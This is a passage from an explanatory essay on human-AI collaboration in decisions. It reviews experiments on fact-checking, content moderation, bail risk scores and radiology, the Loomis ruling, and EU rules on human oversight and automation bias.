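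Everyone in the experiment saw the AI's suggestions from the start. The results therefore show how to make a review task better or worse, but not whether people would have been more accurate if they had read the tables themselves first.

### Showing the AI's assessment or letting it decide

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, studied which cases people should handle. In the first stage of their experiment, 1,501 online participants each judged whether 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. They could search the web and earned more for accurate answers. Each statement appeared with GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that it was true. The researchers had adjusted these estimates so that, for example, about 80% of the statements rated 80% likely to be true were true.

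People were right 73.5% of the time and the AI alone would have been right 73.3%, but each did better on different statements. When the AI gave a statement a 57% chance of being true, people were right about 64% of the time. When it gave an 81% chance, people were right about 79% of the time and would have done better by agreeing with it.

The researchers calculated that the AI should decide whenever its probability was below 33% or above 69%, and people should decide the rest. In the second stage, 2,000 new participants tried five arrangements:

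| Who decides | What people see | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People | No AI assessment | 68.9% |
| People | One of three levels of probability | 72.5% |
| People | The AI's exact probability | 72.3% |
| AI if confident, otherwise people | No individual assessments | 74.7% |
| AI if confident, otherwise people | The AI's exact probability | 74.9% |

When people decided every case, seeing the AI's assessment helped them. But dividing the cases between people and the AI worked better, and once the AI had handled the clear ones, showing people its assessment of the rest made almost no difference.

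People lost accuracy on the clear cases mainly because they were too sure of their own answers. In the first stage, 29% of the statements that participants rated as definitely false were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that removing this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while making people trust the AI's information more would have added only 0.1. They contrast this with earlier research on radiologists, who seemed to understand their own abilities but distrust the AI. Working moderators might be more like the radiologists than like these participants.

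Participants also put in less effort when the AI's confidence was high. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it as certainly true than when the AI gave it a 50% chance of being true. This seems to have made their own judgments only slightly worse.

Nobody in the experiment recorded a judgment and then saw the AI's assessment of the same statement. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that optimally combining people's answers with the AI's would have been right 75.3% of the time, hardly better than the 74.9% from dividing up the cases. They conclude that little is gained by collecting people's assessments. But those assessments came from people who had already seen the AI's number. Independent first judgments might have added more, although the small loss in quality suggests not much more.

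In the current version of the paper, from August 2026, the researchers estimate how accurate decisions would be with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model at the time. With web access, the model alone was right 86.4% of the time. They predict that people who saw its assessments but decided every case would be right only 83.0% of the time. The best division of statements between people and the model would still give people 14% of them, but would raise accuracy only to 86.7%. These predictions assume that people would respond to the new model's probabilities as they did to the old one's.

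Even accurate labels may not help people who see them. In an experiment reported in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), a language model correctly identified 90% of false political news headlines. Seeing its fact-checks didn't significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones, but seeing fact-checks written by humans did.

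### Deciding in advance where the model may act

In Agarwal and colleagues' best arrangement, the AI's confidence determines which cases it decides. Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, had earlier tested letting people write rules for where a model may act instead. They had seen the need for such rules when they let a version of their model report toxic comments in a Reddit community. The moderators asked them to shut it down because it flagged too many harmless comments.

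The researchers asked 240 online workers to choose at least ten keywords each. Most of the workers could search for a word, read comments containing it and see which ones the model classified as toxic. A worker might search for "idiot" and find that the model reliably distinguishes insults from jokes people make about their own mistakes. If she added the word to her list, the model could report comments containing "idiot" that it classified as toxic. It would not act on comments without any of her keywords, so those would need another method or a human reviewer.

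The rules made the model's reports more precise on both Wikipedia and Reddit comments. On the Wikipedia comments, which resembled the model's training data, the model and rules together were also more precise than keywords alone. On the Reddit comments, which resembled it less, reporting every comment that contained a chosen keyword worked better. The gains came from having the model act on fewer comments, so they don't show how much toxic material it would miss.

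This method takes far less time than checking every decision, and people set rules in advance for when to trust the model. But their rules weren't always independent of the model. Workers who saw a list of the words the model relied on most found rules faster than workers who saw only its labels, but their keywords overlapped much more with the model's own. If the model wrongly treats a word as a sign of abuse, such a list could lead people to approve the mistake in advance.

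### Suggestions in disputes between customers and businesses

In *Power Echoes*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2026) studied a task closer to cases in which moderators must decide whom to believe. They asked 50 people to judge disputes between customers and businesses on Dianping, a Chinese review site. In some disputes, the researchers added a show of power to one side's statement, such as an appeal to the site's rules or a threat to complain. They tested ten such additions, and unaided participants showed five biases towards the more powerful side.

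Other participants also saw what they believed was an AI's suggestion, with reasons. The researchers had written the suggestions and reasons using the votes and comments of Dianping users who had judged the same disputes. Most of the biases were weaker among participants who saw the suggestions, but one was stronger and a new one appeared.

The experiment's design could account for much of the improvement. The suggestion supported the same side in the original and altered versions of each dispute, so anyone who followed it would give more similar answers to the two versions, which would look like less bias. The added line might also change a real language model's suggestions, which could then make the bias worse. The experiment shows that consistent suggestions can help people ignore irrelevant details, but it doesn't show that current models give consistent suggestions.

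### What counts as a correct decision

A moderation decision, like an essay score, has no later outcome that shows whether it was right. In a 2024 case, Meta's automated systems flagged a video of a speech in Pakistan's parliament 45 times. One human reviewer decided that it broke the rules on violence and incitement, and another decided that it didn't. Meta's policy experts sided with the second reviewer and the Oversight Board agreed, but their decisions were also judgments about what the rules mean. The rules also change, so a label that was correct one year could be wrong the next. Deodhar and colleagues mention platforms adding policies on Covid vaccine misinformation.

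A blind second review can show whether two people apply a policy the same way but, as with essay markers, they can agree and both be wrong. Some disagreement arises because the post is ambiguous, and a platform that records a single "correct" answer for each post hides this.

Reference labels become even less reliable if the people who made them saw the machine's answer. Suppose a classifier flags 1,000 posts, of which 700 break the rules. Moderators who see its labels confirm all 700 and also accept 120 of the 300 mistaken flags. The platform will then record 820 violations, and the classifier will seem to be right 82% of the time instead of 70%. Meta says it uses every decision its reviewers make to train its technology. If those reviewers see the classifier's label, mistakes like these could end up in its training data. Texas avoids this problem in essay marking by hiding its scoring program's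 scores from markers.

Deodhar and colleagues partly addressed this problem by testing their model on labels that moderators had made without seeing the marked segments. Labeling without this help takes more work, but a platform needs only enough of these labels to test the model.

The records can also be too coarse to check the classifier. According to Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board raises concerns over automated moderation of hate speech*, Meta's reviewers couldn't label a post as Holocaust denial and had to record it as hate speech, so their labels alone couldn't show how well the company's systems detected Holocaust denial.

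Posts that the classifier leaves up are harder to check. If nobody reports them, moderators may never see them, so the platform needs to review a random sample of all posts. But if one post in 1,000 breaks the rules, a sample of 10,000 will contain only about ten violations. With so few, the classifier might catch seven or nine by chance, so the platform would get only a rough estimate of the share it misses overall.

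Even well-studied tasks have unreliable labels. Agarwal and colleagues checked 50 of the statements in their fact-checking database, disagreed with the official label on three and found too little evidence to judge another three. They also checked 20 cases in which GPT-5.6 Sol's answer differed from the official label, and found the label wrong or ambiguous in 12. If that share held for all the model's apparent errors, about 5% of its answers would be clear mistakes, rather than 14%. The samples are small, but they suggest that as models improve, label errors could account for much of the gap between a model's score and a perfect one.

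Better labels will matter more as platforms give more decisions to AI. *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues), written by the Oversight Board's co-chairs, responds to Meta's plan to use more advanced models for moderation by calling for regular audits of the models' performance. Those auditors, too, would need to judge posts without seeing the model's decisions.

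## Who answers for the decision, and does a recorded first judgment change that?

When a decision made with an algorithm's help turns out badly, the person who signed it is usually responsible, but anyone working out who was at fault may find only the algorithm's answer and the final decision on record. Suppose the record shows a 40% risk score and an order to release the defendant. The judge may have studied the case and agreed with the score, changed her mind because of it, or never read the rest of the case file.

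A first judgment would help separate these possibilities. A reviewer could see that she started at 60%, saw a score of 40% and settled on 52%. Over several hundred cases, the reviewer could work out how far she usually moves towards the score and whether moving improves her estimates. This is the main accountability argument for the human-first order. The argument depends on judges recording what they really think and on reviewers reading the record fairly.

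### How the record can mislead

A judge who has to enter a number before seeing the software's score can type 50% every time, and the record of a single case won't show whether the judge chose it carefully. Even conscientious people may take less care, as the evaluators in Ghana did when they knew they would see GPT-4's grade.

The record can also count against the judge whether her first estimate favored jail or release. Suppose she releases anyone with less than a 50% chance of missing court. She first puts a man's risk at 60%, sees a score of 40%, lowers her estimate to 48% and releases him, and he then misses court. A critic can say that she was right the first time and shouldn't have changed her mind because of the score. If she had started at 40%, seen a score of 60% and released him anyway, the critic could say that she ignored a warning. She could have avoided the criticism in either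 case by jailing him.

A judge who expects this kind of criticism may stop revising her estimates, even when revising would make her more accurate. A good revision can still look bad in a single case, and a reviewer who looks only at cases that ended badly will find many such revisions. The reviewer needs a sample drawn from all the judge's cases, regardless of how they ended.

A judge's recorded estimate of risk also captures only part of a score's influence on her. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) reports an experiment with 2,140 lay people in which seeing an algorithm's estimate changed both how much risk they perceived and how they weighed it. In bail cases, participants became more sensitive to increases in risk, which widened the racial gap in detention by 1.9%. In decisions about government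 loans, they became more cautious at every level of risk and gave out 8.3% less aid. To capture both effects, a judge would need to record what she would decide as well as how risky she thinks the defendant is.

### Scores as cover

Esthappan (2024), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, reports interviews with 27 judges in four large American criminal courts. Many doubted the risk scores but still found them useful, partly for defending their decisions. One, whom Esthappan calls Judge Hall, admitted sometimes using a score to justify a decision that a victim opposed. Another, Judge Brown, tries to find out why a score is high, but goes straight to the number when he is in a hurry.

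Esthappan also spent 50 hours watching bail hearings in one of the courts. Most began with the judge announcing that a "statistically validated risk assessment" guided the day's decisions. When a score didn't suit them, judges said they were deciding "despite" it and added a brief, routine comment about the case.

Judges can have good reasons to use a score selectively. Judge Garcia dismissed a high score for a 62-year-old caught with a tenth of a gram of crack because the score reflected a long criminal history. She also detained a low-scoring defendant who had used a gun with a high-capacity magazine, a fact the tool didn't take into account. She may have used private information well in both cases. But a judge who had already made up her mind for worse reasons could have given the same explanations.

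Esthappan concludes that the scores give judges more discretion and help them justify harsh decisions. The interviews support the first claim better than the second, because some of the judges' examples were lenient and the study didn't measure outcomes.

Recording first judgments would make this kind of cover easier to detect. If a judge cites the score whenever it matches what she has already written and dismisses it whenever it doesn't, the score probably isn't influencing her much. But these courts would have to rearrange their hearings to collect first judgments. A pretrial officer presents the score first, then the lawyers argue, often for only a few minutes, and then the judge decides. Before the hearing, judges have only the police account of the arrest, so a judgment recorded then would rest on one side's story. To get a judgment informed by both sides, the court would have to hear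 the lawyers first, keep them from mentioning the score, and reveal it at the end.

### Does agreeing with an algorithm protect a judge from blame?

Some judges evidently think so, and the same belief could explain Albright's finding, which McKay also describes, that recommendations changed bail decisions in Kentucky even though the predictions stayed the same. The public doesn't seem to share that belief. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024), in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, asked more than 2,700 Americans about a judge who gives probation to a repeat drunk driver who then kills a pedestrian.

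On a 100-point scale, people blamed the judge about 9 points more if an algorithm had recommended probation than if the judge had decided alone, and about 6 points more if the algorithm had recommended jail and the judge had overruled it. The two increases weren't clearly different, and in a second experiment with 1,423 people neither was large enough to rule out chance. People also blamed the algorithm when it had been wrong, but they didn't blame the judge any less as a result.

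People differed in ways the averages don't show. When the judge overruled the algorithm, people with the most trust in experts assigned about 33% more blame than those with the least. When the judge agreed with it, some people seem to have felt that the judge had given up the job of judging. Ozer and colleagues are cautious about that last result, but it suggests that proof of independent thought might protect a judge from blame. They didn't test this, and their scenarios covered only mistaken releases.

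A medical experiment comes closer to testing it. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed bleeding in a patient's brain although an AI system had correctly flagged the scan. When the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's warning, 74.7% of jurors sided with the patient. When the radiologist had read it both before and after the warning, 52.9% did. (Penn State Health News' *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) describes jurors as almost 50% more likely to side with the patient after a single reading, but these figures imply 41%.)

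The first reading protected the radiologist considerably but didn't help the patient, because the radiologist made the same mistake and rejected the same correct warning in both versions. Jurors may also have been rewarding the extra care of a second look, since no group read about a radiologist who looked twice after seeing the warning. The study also had no group that read about a radiologist who was right at first and then switched to the AI's wrong answer, and a record of that change could be very damaging in court.

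Fear of blame could still push professionals towards the machine's answer. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) cites American experiments in which lay jurors were more likely to hold doctors liable for rejecting AI advice. A doctor who knows this has a reason to abandon a correct first judgment.

### *State v. Loomis*

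The best-known American ruling on risk scores at sentencing is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Loomis had pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and to driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Prosecutors said he had also driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. His sentencing report included his COMPAS risk scores, which were high on all three scales. It also warned that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether an offender went to prison.

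The trial judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk scores. The sentences added up to six years in prison and five under supervision. Loomis appealed, arguing that using COMPAS violated his right to due process, partly because its maker kept the method secret.

The court upheld the sentence but set limits for future cases. A judge may consider a COMPAS score but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely be supervised in the community. The judge must explain what other factors "independently support" the sentence. Any sentencing report that includes a score must also carry a written warning. Among other things, the warning must state that the scores describe groups rather than individuals, and that some studies have raised questions about whether they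 disproportionately rate minority offenders as high-risk.

These rules don't require a judge to form an independent view. A judge's reasons can be strong enough to support a sentence on their own even if the judge thought of them only after seeing the score. Those reasons may also draw on some of the same information as the score. The court counted Loomis's criminal history as a separate factor, but COMPAS also uses a defendant's criminal file.

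The trial judge later said the sentence would have been "exactly the same" without COMPAS, and the Supreme Court accepted this. It may well be true, because the judge believed the prosecution's account of the shooting. But Koehler and Beauregard's experiment showed that people are poor at working out what they would have thought without advice they have already seen. A decision written down before the judge saw the score would have been much better evidence.

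In a separate opinion, Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. Only a judge who knows what she would have decided without the score can be confident that she considered it without relying on it. Loomis's lawyer acknowledged that he wouldn't have challenged the sentence if the judge had never referred to COMPAS. A judge influenced by a score can therefore make an appeal less likely by not mentioning it.

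The warning doesn't seem to make people more careful in the way the court hoped. In *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*, Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) tested it on 878 Americans with jury experience, using 50 past cases. The warning changed people's estimates of the risk and their confidence, but not their decisions about bail. Using plainer language or adding that the program wasn't very accurate made essentially no difference. The warning also had no effect on decisions when participants saw the program's prediction without deciding first, so people's attachment to an earlier answer doesn't fully explain why it failed.

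People followed the program less when the researchers combined strong graphical warnings with feedback and payment for accuracy, but they also became more likely to reject its advice when that advice was closer to the truth. A general warning gives a judge reason to be suspicious of the scores but doesn't help her work out which ones are wrong.

### What European law and guidance for judges require

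Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer), and disregard or reverse the system's output. High-risk uses include grading students, predicting re-offending and helping judges apply the law. The EU has postponed the duties for these uses to December 2027, and for AI built into regulated products to August 2028.

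Article 14 doesn't specify whether people should make their own judgment before or after seeing the system's answer. For systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, it generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, but both are checking an answer the system has already given.

Another part of the Act does favour one version of judging first. Under Article 6, a program used in a sensitive area can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it only looks for unusual patterns in decisions people have already made and isn't meant to replace or influence those decisions without proper human review. The Act's example is a program that checks a teacher's grades afterwards for inconsistencies. The exemption excludes systems that profile individuals, so it wouldn't cover a typical risk score.

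Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects. A separate directive covers criminal courts. According to guidelines from European data protection authorities, a decision still counts as solely automated if the human involvement is only a token gesture, and the person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

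In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice applied this article to SCHUFA, a German company that rates people's credit. It ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. An employee's signature on the loan refusal doesn't rule that out. If loan officers recorded their own decisions before seeing the score, the lender would have evidence of how strongly they drew on it, though that evidence could count against the lender.

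Under the Digital Services Act, online platforms must have qualified staff supervise decisions on complaints about content moderation and may not decide these complaints by automated means alone. The Act doesn't specify whether the staff should see the classifier's answer before forming a view. The English exam regulator's rules on marking also require human involvement without specifying the order.

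Recent guidance for judges seems to do the same. The AI guidance for judges in England and Wales, updated in October 2025, holds them personally responsible for material produced in their name. Interim guidance for American federal courts, from July 2025, warns against delegating decisions to AI and recommends checking its output. Both mainly concern generative AI, such as chatbots that summarise documents or draft text, and neither appears to tell judges to reach a view before consulting the AI.

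### Reasons for overrides or for every decision

Some courts require judges to give a reason only when they depart from the algorithm's recommendation. In Kentucky, a reason of a few words was enough. This rule makes disagreeing more work than agreeing, so it probably makes judges defer more. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, participants deferred more to an AI when correcting its figures took extra work.

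Whether that is good depends on the quality of the overrides, which varied a lot between judges in the mid-Atlantic bail study. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that judges often override risk tools and that there is little evidence on when this helps. Written reasons could provide some evidence. But if judges have to explain only their overrides, researchers can't compare those explanations with the reasons for following the algorithm, and a judge can approve every recommendation without reading the file or giving a reason.

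The alternative is to require reasons for every decision. *Loomis* requires them whenever a judge uses COMPAS at sentencing, and Justice Shirley Abrahamson wanted judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses as well. The Digital Services Act also requires platforms to tell users why they restricted content and whether they used automated means. Requiring reasons whether people agree or disagree with the algorithm favours neither choice in principle, but people who have to explain hundreds of decisions tend to use stock phrases, as the judges Esthappan watched did.

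No published trial seems to have compared the two rules in court. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000), a laboratory study, found that people made fewer errors from over-relying on an automated aid when they were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. That is encouraging, but being accountable for results is different from writing a reason for each case. Rules and official encouragement may also have limited effect on judges. *Judging Risk* (Garrett and Monahan, 2020) found that judges in Virginia varied widely in how they used risk assessments at sentencing, although others had held up the state's system as a national model.

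Recording first judgments would make a third rule possible. It would require a judge to give a reason whenever her first judgment and the algorithm's recommendation pointed to different decisions, whether or not she then changed her mind, so the burden would be the same for revising as for standing firm. This would take less time than explaining every decision. At the rate of disagreement in Berger and colleagues' pooled datasets, judges would have to explain only about a third of their decisions. But a busy judge could avoid the extra writing by entering whatever first judgment she expected to match the algorithm's recommendation.
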